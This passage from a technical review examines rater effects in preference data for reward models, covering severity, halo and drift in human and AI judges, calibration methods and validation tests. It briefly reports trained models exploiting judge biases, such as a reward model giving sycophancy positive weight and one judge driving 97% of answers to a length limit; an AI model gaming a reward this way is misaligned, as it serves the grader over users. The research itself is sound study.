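A tired rater has a lower a_jt for that period, so those choices have less influence on the reward. A change in the rater's taste appears in w_jt. Few raters make enough judgements for the developer to estimate both parameters separately for each rater every week, so the developer could let the whole group's parameters follow a random walk and pull each rater's parameters towards the group's.

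If the group's preference for cautious answers grows in March, the developer has to decide whether the reward model should learn the March preference or the earlier one. The March preference is right if new guidelines asked for more caution, but the earlier one may be better if raters were tired and chose the safe option. Anchor pairs can rule out another possible explanation, that the cautious answers themselves became more useful in March.

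Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead give old comparisons less weight. For a comparison made in period t, when the current period is T, the loss is

loss = −γ^(T−t−1) log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 periods. After 100 periods, the weighted data are about as informative as 39 periods of equally weighted data. The weighting protects against outdated preferences, but it loses considerable information when nothing has changed.

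Son and colleagues applied the weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They simulated a sudden change by labelling the earlier comparisons with one reward model and the later ones with another. The weighted method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO, but only when the switch came late and affected most of the pairs. The two methods did about equally well when 70% or fewer of the preferences changed, and real changes in raters will seldom reverse more than that. They also simulated a more gradual change, from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Accuracy was above 60% with the weights and around 55% without them.

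Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important. This helps when guidelines have been revised or facts have changed, but it increases the effect of rater fatigue. In a 20-week project with γ = 0.95 per week, the last ten weeks get 63% of the total weight. If the raters were tired by then, equal weights would be better, and weights based on reliability would be better still.

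When new guidelines and fatigue coincide, the developer can have rested raters judge a sample of the disputed pairs again under the new guidelines. If they make the same choices as the tired raters, the change in choices probably reflects revised standards, but if they return to the earlier choices, fatigue probably caused it.

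## Treating AI judges as raters

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score responses or choose between them. Like a human annotator, it can score harshly, show halo effects or favour long answers. It isn't subject to fatigue, but its scoring can change suddenly when its provider releases a new version.

AI judges now label or check a large share of preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used them with reward models to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about one million pairs. In a small test, filtering pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by annotators raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over unaided AI labelling.

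When one judge labels a whole dataset, no other rater's biases offset its own. Suppose the weight annotators give to response length varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 100 annotators will typically be within about 0.05 of zero. If a single AI judge with a weight of 0.5 labels every pair, the reward model learns that 0.5 weight. Written instructions may not prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between responses under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, and a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

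Liu, Harrington and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) trained the same small language model five times, changing only the AI judge that scored its answers against a rubric. The five trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers, up from 0.257 before training. Constant severity can't explain the spread, because the training method standardises scores within each group of eight answers to the same prompt, which removes any constant offset. The judges must have differed in which answers they scored higher or in how well they told answers apart. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers hit a length limit, up from 4% before training.

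### Severity in an audit of twelve judges

The most detailed evidence on AI judges as raters comes from essay marking. In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models from four providers score 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five attributes. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a 2012 automated scoring competition. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English essays were scored. The study took about 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

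On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge (Llama 3.3 70B) averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest (Claude Sonnet 4.6) averaged 189 points below them. That is a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet every judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

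Two trained raters scored each ASAP essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The highest and lowest averages among the 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because there were more judges than human raters, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as among the humans.

Severity also depended on the prompt. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the judges' order of severity (Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means the same order), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). Examples in the prompt can also affect severity. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge of answers about videos accepted about 82% of them when most of the examples in its prompt showed acceptance, which was 27 percentage points more than with less skewed examples on one dataset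 and 16 points more on another. Examples skewed just as strongly towards rejection did not make the judge harsher.

To test whether severity affects which judges look best, Sunkavalli then estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by their agreement with the human scores before and after the subtraction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in weighted kappa, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. Severity adjustment therefore did not demonstrably change the ranking. However, the test could hardly have detected a change among the best judges, since the top five were only 0.031 apart.

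The judges' severity also varied with the human score. They averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated. For the ASAP essays, Sunkavalli removed the artefact by grouping essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they did not compress it on the third and stretched it on the fourth.

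### A halo comparison that reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo with the residual correlations described earlier. In the preregistered comparison, he compared the judges' results on the ENEM essays with those of trained raters on two sets of ASAP essays. The judges' correlations averaged 0.26. The human raters' were close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, so the judges appeared to be at or above the human range.

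However, the judges and the people had scored different essays, on different attributes and in different languages. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same ASAP essays as the human raters, on the same attributes, and for each set fitted one model to the scores from both groups.

| Essay set | Residual halo, AI judges | Residual halo, two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
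| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, so there is no credible evidence that the judges exceeded the human range. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because this second check was not preregistered.

The human raters' figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although their scores had not changed. One likely reason is that, without any halo, residual correlations tend to be below zero when a model has only two raters per essay, and much closer to zero when it has 13. Another is that most of the scores used to estimate an essay's quality come from the 11 AI judges. If both human raters see merit in an essay that the AI judges miss, all of their scores for it will be higher than the model expects, which looks like halo. The second analysis may therefore overstate human halo.

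Scoring each attribute in a separate call reduced halo. In a test of six cheaper judges on 125 essays, it cut the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 and lowered the correlation for five of the six judges. Each call leaves out the earlier scores but still includes the whole essay, which may be why about half of the halo remained.

### What repeated calls improve

Developers often call a judge several times and average the scores. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in ENEM scores shows that this can achieve little.

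| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| A judge's stable opinion of a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 7.8% |
| Essay prompt | 3.5% |
| Judge severity on particular prompts | 1.0% |

Repeating calls reduces only the 7.8% that comes from variation between calls. With one call, a randomly chosen judge's score for an essay typically differs from the panel's average by about 98 points. Three calls reduce this to 92, and more calls cannot bring it below 88. Nine of the judges met the usual self-consistency standard of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between calls came from the random sampling setting, so lowering that setting would remove that part at no cost.

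Accuracy was a bigger problem than consistency. Even with three calls, the best judge's error was at least as large as the typical difference between two trained raters on three of the four ASAP sets.

Repeated calls also add little to pairwise choices. Yang, Hou and Yang took majority votes on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one call and 48.2% with five. Errors from repeated calls to the Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 or more, so five votes contained barely more information than one. The correlations were around 0.7 for the MiniMax judges, which made five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

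Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ. In *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed on more than 90% of preference pairs, while agreement among people was close to 80%. *TaP* takes its agreement figures as a sign that AI labels reflect human preferences, but judges that share a bias would also agree. Sunkavalli's 12 judges averaged about 88 points below the human ENEM scores, so the panel's mean would still be too harsh.

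Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that averaging the rewards from two judges produced a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores of 0.296 and 0.338 from using each judge alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Disagreement between judges can therefore help identify unreliable rewards.

### New versions as new raters

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same ENEM essays. A negative shift means the newer model is harsher. The last column gives a 90% interval for the change in agreement (weighted kappa) with the human scores.

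| Version change | Shift in average score | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance could plausibly produce. Agreement also changed in four of the five cases, which refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity would change while agreement stayed the same. The direction of the severity shifts was unpredictable even within one family, since Sonnet first became more lenient and then much harsher. Changes in the hosting software could have contributed to the shifts, because the study tested models only through one company's service.

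Models of drift in human raters usually let severity change gradually from one period to the next. A version change in an AI judge is sudden, so it makes more sense to treat the new version as a new rater, as with a retrained annotator. Recording the judge's model name is not always enough to identify the version, because a provider can point the same name at a different version.

A better safeguard is to have the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of anchor essays. With 20 essays, comparing each essay's old and new scores detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift required about 100 essays. Developers should collect the old version's scores early, because a provider may withdraw a model without much warning, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the study.

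### What calibration leaves uncorrected

A developer can correct an AI judge using human scores for some of the essays it scored. Sunkavalli tried several corrections based on 100 human-scored essays and measured the root mean squared error on other ENEM essays.

| Correction | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average offset | 160 |
| Adjust the offset and the spread of scores | 154 |
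| Match the two score distributions percentile by percentile | 178 |

A simple offset estimated from ten essays reduced the error to 167, so most of the benefit comes from a small sample. Percentile matching did worse because 100 essays are too few to estimate a whole distribution.

The offset accounts for only about 30% of the squared error. Much of the rest comes from disagreements between a judge and the human markers about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't correct. The human scores, which came from online marking platforms, also contain errors.

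The errors that remain after calibration matter for decisions about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration and 10% afterwards, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise uses human labels to estimate how often a judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. These estimates can correct an overall pass rate, but they don't identify which labels are wrong.

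### Rasch studies of hate speech and summaries

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol compared the severity of nine language models with that of the 11,143 people who annotated the Measuring Hate Speech corpus by answering ten questions about social media comments. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from the human annotators, then estimated the models' severities on the same scale. All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median annotator. Across a wider group of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and the threshold for flagging).

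A single severity estimate for each model hid large differences between questions. The models were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" than their general severity predicted, but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read these extreme questions more literally. Severity also varied with the group a comment attacked, and all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. A 2026 conference paper on essay marking, also called *Judging the Judges*, similarly found that its model was about as severe as a human expert overall, but more lenient on ideas and harsher on language conventions.

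Another Rasch study, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined whether the same cases are hard for people and AI judges to rate. Cong and colleagues had 17 open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, rate 1,600 news summaries on four attributes. They fitted one Rasch model to these ratings and another to ratings by eight people. For each summary and attribute, they averaged the absolute residuals to measure how much the ratings varied after accounting for the summary's quality, the raters' severity and the attribute's difficulty.

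AI and human quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 between the larger models and the three human experts. The scatter in AI ratings and the scatter in human ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.09 in both analyses. Some of that weakness is expected, because an average of only eight human residuals is noisy. AI ratings scattered most on consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims), and human ratings on coherence. Low scatter doesn't show that the judges are right, since all 17 may accept the same false claim.

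| | Essays | Hate speech | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 12 | 9 in the main analyses | 17 |
| Scale | Zero set by human scores of the same essays | Fixed by earlier human ratings | Separate for people and AI |
| Calls per judgement | At least 3 | 1 | 1, without random sampling |
| Main difference from people | Overall severity | Severity by question and target group | Which cases produce scattered ratings |

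Only the essay study can separate a judge's random variation from its stable opinion of a text, because it repeated the scoring.

AI judges are harsh on some tasks and lenient on others. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from four AI judges and clinical experts on replies to people seeking mental health support. Chatbots wrote most of the replies. The judges were mostly more lenient than the experts, by as much as 0.82 points on a five-point scale for empathy. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's severity on the task it will be used for.

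### From essay scores to preference pairs

Severity, the largest effect in Sunkavalli, matters least for ordinary preference data. When one judge scores both responses to a prompt, its constant offset cancels, as an annotator's does, so the corrections that cut the error from 191 points to 154 would not change which response wins in any pair. Severity would matter if different judges, or different versions of one judge, scored the two responses. For example, an essay scored by Sonnet 4.6 would lose by an average of 133 points to an equally good one scored by Sonnet 4.5.

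The disagreements that remain after calibration do affect pairwise comparisons. If scores follow a normal distribution, correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 mean that a judge would put about 66% to 69% of random pairs of essays in the same order as the human scores. This is a rough guide to preference data, because two chatbot responses to one prompt are often closer in quality than two random essays, and because the judges scored the essays without first writing out their reasoning.

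The order of the responses can also affect a judge's choice in pairwise comparisons, a problem that can't show up in essay scoring. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its choices when the two responses swapped places. A developer can find these cases by calling the judge once in each order, then drop them or record them as ties.

Correcting a judge's preferences requires trusted labels for some pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, have the AI judge label the trusted pairs as well, and use the difference to correct the training loss:

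corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with trusted label) over the trusted pairs

The second term estimates how much the judge's bias has distorted the loss. It includes weights that adjust for differences between the responses in the two sets. This correction can change which response the trained model favours, unlike subtracting a constant from a judge's scores.

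Xia and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using a judge they had biased towards length. With trusted labels for 20% of the data, the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% when they just mixed the trusted labels with the biased judge's. Using trusted labels throughout gave 81.6%. Claude Haiku 5.5, an AI model, supplied the trusted labels and also judged these results. A separate GPT judge found a similar gain, from 71.9% to 74.1%. The experiment shows that the method can move a model towards a chosen rater's preferences, but showing that it can do so for human preferences would require trusted labels from people.

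## Training a reward model with rater corrections

Developers can account for rater differences before, during or after reward-model training. They can first fit a rater model to the judgements, then train the reward model on the corrected scores. They can also learn the rater parameters and the reward model jointly. Or they can leave a trained reward model unchanged and convert its scores to each rater's scale.

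| | Correct first | Train jointly | Calibrate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Linked ratings, or many comparisons per rater | Rater identifiers, with prompts assigned at random | At least five or so ratings from each rater |
| Uncertainty about raters | Lost unless the developer passes it on | Affects the rewards, but the fit doesn't report it | Built into the calibration, which ignores errors in the rewards |
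| Typical failure | The network learns errors in the corrected scores as quality | The network learns the raters' bias before the rater parameters do | Predicted ratings improve but the reward model doesn't |
| Can change which response wins | Yes | Yes | No, if every slope is positive |

### Correcting the scores first

```
fit a rater model to the linked ratings
for each response i:
    q[i]  = estimated quality, corrected for rater effects
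    se[i] = standard error of q[i]
    w[i]  = 1 / (se[i]^2 + v)
train R to minimise the sum of
    w[i] * (R(prompt[i], response[i]) - q[i])^2
```

R is the reward network, and v is the variance in quality that the network couldn't predict even from perfect scores. Responses with more precise scores get more weight, but v prevents a few responses with many ratings from dominating.

The type of quality estimate affects the reward gaps the network learns. Bayesian software usually reports estimates already pulled towards the average, and the pull is stronger for responses with fewer ratings. If quality and rating error both have a variance of 1, a response with one rating keeps half of its apparent distance from the average, and a response with four ratings keeps 80%. If medical answers have one rating each and other answers have four, the network will learn reward gaps between medical answers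 that are only about 63% as large as they should be relative to the gaps between other answers.

One way to avoid this is to fix the rater parameters and train the network on the raw ratings:

loss = −log P(rating | R(x,y), severity and thresholds of rater j)

This loss needs no separate quality estimate for each response, so it suits data with one rating per response. For comparisons, the developer can first estimate each rater's reliability a_j and then train with −log σ(a_j [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]).

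Errors in estimated severity are harder to account for when training the reward model, because they shift all of a rater's responses together and the weights above treat errors as independent. A developer can draw several plausible sets of rater parameters from the fitted model, train a reward model with each set, and see how much the rewards change.

#### Hate speech scores

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) trained a text model this way in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. For their Measuring Hate Speech corpus, crowdworkers answered ten questions about each of 50,070 social media comments. *Rating the Raters* later put the same questions to AI models. Each worker judged 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, and each ordinary comment went to four workers. The researchers grouped the comments in fours that ranged from supportive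 to hateful, so that no worker would see only mild or only extreme ones. The overlapping batches linked all the workers into one network.

They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model and removed workers who gave poor-quality answers. The comments' scores and the workers' severities each had a reliability of 0.94.

Their best network took the comment and the worker's estimated severity as inputs and predicted the answers to the ten questions. It then used the Rasch parameters to convert those answers to a score, rather than predicting the Rasch score directly. The table compares three versions based on the same language model, RoBERTa-Large.

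| What the network predicts | Mean absolute error | Correlation with Rasch score |
|---|---|---|
| The Rasch score | 0.861 | 0.839 |
| Ten answers, as ordered categories | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| Ten answers, as unordered categories | 0.849 | 0.843 |

Predicting the answers separately reduced the error by only 1.4%. All three networks were also judged against the Rasch scores, and none was trained on plain averages. The results therefore show that a text model can learn Rasch scores, but not that adjusting for raters improved the model.

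Kennedy and colleagues sampled answers from the network's predicted probabilities instead of always using the most probable answer. Accuracy improved with more samples, up to about 16 or 32. Sampling accounts for the network's uncertainty about the answers, but not for errors in the estimates of the workers' severity.

#### Essay scorers

Uto and Okano directly compared adjusted and unadjusted training scores. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024) describes the method and the data. For the data, 38 untrained crowdworkers scored 1,805 student essays on a five-point scale, with about four raters per essay and about 195 essays per rater. The workers varied greatly in quality, and the correlation between each worker's scores and the essays' original exam scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.81.

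Uto and Okano first estimated each essay's quality with the generalised many-facet model, which accounts for raters' severity, scale use and reliability. They then trained neural networks to predict those estimates from the text. To test the method, they chose one of each essay's scores at random, trained a scorer on the resulting dataset, and repeated this ten times. Scorers trained on adjusted scores gave more consistent predictions across the ten datasets than scorers trained on raw scores, whichever network they used.

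The test favoured the adjustment, because Uto and Okano had estimated the rater parameters from all the ratings beforehand. A project with only one rating per essay couldn't estimate them as well. Consistent results also aren't necessarily accurate. Bayesian estimates from a single rating lie closer to the average than the rating itself does, which may make the ten training sets more alike even if the adjustment for raters is poor.

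Later essay-scoring research has adopted the approach. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?* trained scorers on ratings adjusted for severity alone, to keep the rater model simple. This adjustment may leave most of the rater effects in place. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) analysed five years of essay marking and estimated that rater effects typically changed a grade by 2 points out of 50, and by at least 5 points for 10% of essays. Most of the effect came from unreliability, which subtracting severity can't remove, although a network trained on many essays can average some of it out.

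Uto and Aramaki used a trained scorer to link groups that shared no essays or raters. They split the 1,805 essays and 38 raters into two such groups and trained the scorer on the first group's adjusted scores. The scorer then predicted the quality of the second group's essays. They used only the mean and spread of these predictions to put the second group's estimates on the first group's scale. The table gives typical errors for the second group, averaged over eight splits of the data.

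| Linking method | Error in essay quality | Error in rater severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Five shared essays | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Ten shared essays | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Trained scorer, nothing shared | 0.34 | 0.25 |

A reward model could link two vendors' annotators in the same way. However, the scorer's predictions were not extreme enough. In the four splits where the second group's essays were much weaker, their average quality was −0.73, but the scorer predicted −0.45. The missing 0.28 made the raters look harsher than they were. All the essays also answered the same question, so the predictions will be less reliable if two vendors handle different kinds of prompts.

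AI judges' scores can also be corrected before training. *R²LR* (2026), a method for training reward models for image editing, assumes that an AI judge's score is either informative but biased or a guess. It estimates the probability of each using human-scored anchors, then holds these estimates fixed and corrects the judge's scores. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a psychometric score as the reward, but its parameters describe rubric criteria (their difficulty and discrimination), not raters.

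### Learning rater parameters and rewards together

Joint training adds rater parameters to the reward model's loss. In the version below, f is a feature such as length, m is the raters' average bias towards it, e[j] is rater j's deviation from that average, and a[j] is the rater's reliability.

```
start with m = 0, every e[j] = 0 and every a[j] = 1
for each comparison by rater j:
    gap  = R(prompt, chosen) - R(prompt, rejected)
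    bias = (m + e[j]) * (f(chosen) - f(rejected))
    loss = -log sigmoid(a[j] * gap + bias)
           + penalty on large e[j] and on a[j] far from 1
    update R, m, e[j] and a[j]
keep R and leave out the rater parameters
```

The penalty provides partial pooling. It also keeps the estimates finite for a rater who always chooses the longer response.

Suppose two responses currently have equal rewards, only one has the feature, and a rater with a reliability of 1 has a bias of 1 towards that feature. The gradient on the reward gap is 0.27 if the rater picks the response with the feature and 0.73 if the rater picks the other. A choice against the rater's bias therefore changes the rewards almost three times as much as a choice in line with it.

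Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested similar bias parameters but left out the reliabilities. They added the parameters to DPO, which has no separate reward model, but note that the same term works in a reward model's loss. In one experiment, each response ended with a signature, and 60 simulated annotators were given biases towards names associated with women and with Black people. Another experiment used the real annotators of MultiPref and treated response length as the bias. The table gives results for the smaller of the two main models, which has half a billion parameters.

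| Behaviour of the language model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with bias parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a woman's name | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Probability of a name associated with Black people | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 289 | 385 | 335–341 |

The method removed most of the planted bias, partly because the simulated annotators followed exactly the formula that the method fits. On MultiPref, it removed about half of the extra length, but nobody knows how much of that length was bias, since longer answers are sometimes better.

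The estimated biases of the simulated annotators correlated at 0.95 or more with the planted values, but using individual estimates hardly affected the trained language model. A single bias parameter shared by all annotators gave almost the same name probabilities, because a language model gets no information about which annotator it is writing for and can learn only what annotators have in common. Individual parameters are still useful for finding biased annotators, and they may matter more when assignment is uneven.

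How the software represents the average bias also matters. If all 60 annotators have free parameters and there is no shared m, each parameter learns from only one annotator's choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the average bias then moves 60 times more slowly under ordinary gradient descent. Meanwhile, the network learns from every comparison and can fit the bias as if it were quality.

Comparisons cannot show how much of a shared preference is bias, so the developer has to decide whether to include m. In these experiments, starting m at zero and training it assigned most of the shared preference to the raters, while leaving m out assigns all of it to quality. The method corrects only the features that the developer lists. When Ferrara and colleagues listed one of the two name biases, they removed only part of it, and the other stayed in the language model.

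For ratings, joint training would replace the feature bias with a severity parameter, which makes it essential to assign raters to answers at random. If harsh raters score all the medical answers, the network can fit their low scores by giving medical text lower rewards, without any change to the severity parameters.

### Calibrating a finished reward model

Raj's PEBS is the simplest of the three approaches to add to an existing system. It predicts rater j's rating as

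rating = α_j × reward + β_j

where α_j is the rater's slope and β_j is the rater's offset.

```
train R on everyone's comparisons, then freeze it
for each rater j:
    regress j's ratings on R to get a slope and an offset
    estimate the sampling variance V of each
estimate T, the true variance between raters, for slopes and offsets
for each slope and offset:
    weight   = T / (T + V)
    estimate = weight * own value + (1 - weight) * average value
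```

On PRISM's 100-point scale, the offsets had an estimated true variance of 115.7, and ratings had a standard deviation of 23.5 around the predictions. If we centre the rewards for each rater, the sampling variance of an offset based on six ratings is 23.5² / 6 = 92. The weight is 115.7 / (115.7 + 92) = 0.56. A rater whose six ratings averaged 15 points higher than expected would get an offset of 0.56 × 15 = 8.4 points above average.

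| Number of ratings | Sampling variance | Weight | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 0.81 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 14.3 |

Slopes take more data to estimate. Their true variance was about 26, so if the rewards for a rater's six responses had a variance of 1, the weight on the rater's own slope would be only 0.22.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters, using a reward model trained on 26,876 of the dataset's preference pairs.

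| Calibration | Typical error in points | Change from common calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate slope and offset, no pooling | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate slope and offset, pooled | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Pooling the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and pooling the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Pooling the offsets still reduced the error when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses. Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning that some people give high ratings and others give low ones. Pair accuracy stayed at 0.6834.

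The 8.58% figure also overstates the gain on new conversations, because the random split could put ratings from one conversation in both the calibration and the test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. PEBS predicted worse than the common calibration with only about three ratings per person, but better with five or more. Separate estimates for each person, without pooling, needed about 20 ratings to match the common calibration.

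Predictions got worse for 392 of the raters, or 28.1%. Some would look worse by chance, because each rater has few test ratings. But pooling also causes real errors for raters who use the scale in extreme ways, especially if they gave few ratings. If these raters come mostly from under-represented groups, the method will serve those groups worse, and Raj recommends checking for this.

Raj also provides a formula that uses a small pilot to predict the gain. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets of continuous ratings. On MultiPref, whose annotators chose between a few ordered labels, it predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Treating ordered labels as continuous ratings can therefore make calibration look much more promising than it is.

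#### Base models on which calibration failed

The method sometimes makes predictions much worse. Raj also applied it to HelpSteer2, which doesn't include annotators' identities, and treated its five attributes as if they were five raters. The table shows how much calibration reduced the error in predicting coherence. Negative numbers mean the error increased.

| Base model | Trained to predict coherence | Trained to predict verbosity |
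|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% | 43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% | 42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | 43% |

The error more than doubled for Yi and nearly tripled for Llama, while the Mistral result was too uncertain to count as a gain. The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence score to every response, which leaves little variation for fitting a slope. Raj found this pattern in only a few models and does not claim that it caused the failures.

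The gains in the last column are odd because calibration helped most reliably on coherence, which the models had not learned to predict. It increased the error for all four models on verbosity, which they had learned. Much of the gain on coherence may therefore come from learning the attribute's average score, similar to how the PRISM gain came mostly from offsets.

These failures may not apply to human raters. On PRISM and PluriHarms, calibration reduced error with all three reward models that Raj tried, including one based on Llama. A developer should still check that a reward model's scores vary enough before calibrating them.

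#### Two claims that need another explanation

Raj reports that calibration improved the log-likelihood of held-out choices by 5.7% and attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets, but as explained earlier, the gain must come from those raters' slopes. Unusual offsets and shallow slopes may go together. A rater who gives almost everything a 95 has a high offset and, because the scale ends at 100, a shallow slope. One who gives almost everything a 5 also has a shallow slope, but with a low offset. Raj's reported correlation of 0.09 between slopes and offsets would miss this pattern because the slopes are shallow at both extremes.

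One way to test this is to set every offset to zero and recalculate the likelihood, which should stay exactly the same. If it changes, the calculation has mixed different raters' scores or contains another error.

Raj also used the calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on them with DPO. Raj reports that pair accuracy on held-out raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and by 12.9 for a Mistral model, but doesn't say whether the held-out labels were the raters' original choices or also came from the calibrated rewards.

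The reward model agreed with new raters' original choices 64% of the time. A language model that copied the reward model's preferences perfectly would score 64% on the original labels but 100% on the reward model's labels. An increase in accuracy on relabelled pairs would show only that a reward model's preferences are easier to predict than people's.

Even if the held-out labels were original, calibration for individual raters couldn't explain the gain, because a positive slope doesn't change which response wins. Relabelling with the uncalibrated reward model should work just as well, and Raj would need to include that comparison. Replacing people's inconsistent choices with a reward model's more consistent ones could still help, but that benefit would have nothing to do with how raters use the scale.

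### Validating a correction

These problems suggest a series of tests, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Recover known values.** Simulate ratings or choices with known qualities and rater effects, keeping the real pattern of who judged what, and check that the method recovers them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this for a model of how much annotators disagree. It simulates ten votes per pair from a known reward and a known amount of noise, and varies how many anchor labels are available and how accurate they are. Some simulations should break the method's assumptions, for example by making raters harsher on some topics than on others.

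2. **Shuffle the rewards and the rater identifiers.** If a gain survives when the rewards are assigned to the wrong responses, it comes from the raters' average scores. If it survives when the identifiers are assigned to the wrong judgements, it doesn't depend on knowing the individual raters.

3. **Test on new raters and new conversations.** A new rater has no estimated parameters, so this test shows whether the reward model itself has improved. The test labels must be the raters' original choices. The best comparison is with a reward model trained on the same data without the correction.

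4. **Test on independent anchors.** New raters may share the old raters' biases, so the developer also needs pairs in which the better response is known from other evidence, such as a factual check. These anchors must play no part in fitting the correction. If the corrected and uncorrected reward models disagree on 10% of 400 anchor pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. An improvement of one point would be too small to detect.

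5. **Train a language model with each reward model.** Raj cites research by Rezk and colleagues that found only weak rank correlations, from 0.08 to 0.31, between reward models' pair accuracy and the accuracy of the language models trained with them. Better pair accuracy is therefore no guarantee of better answers.

The last test needs judges without the bias the developer wants to remove. Ferrara and colleagues used another reward model as the judge and deleted the signatures before it scored the responses. They couldn't remove length in the same way, and with the larger language model, the judge gave higher scores to methods that produced longer answers.

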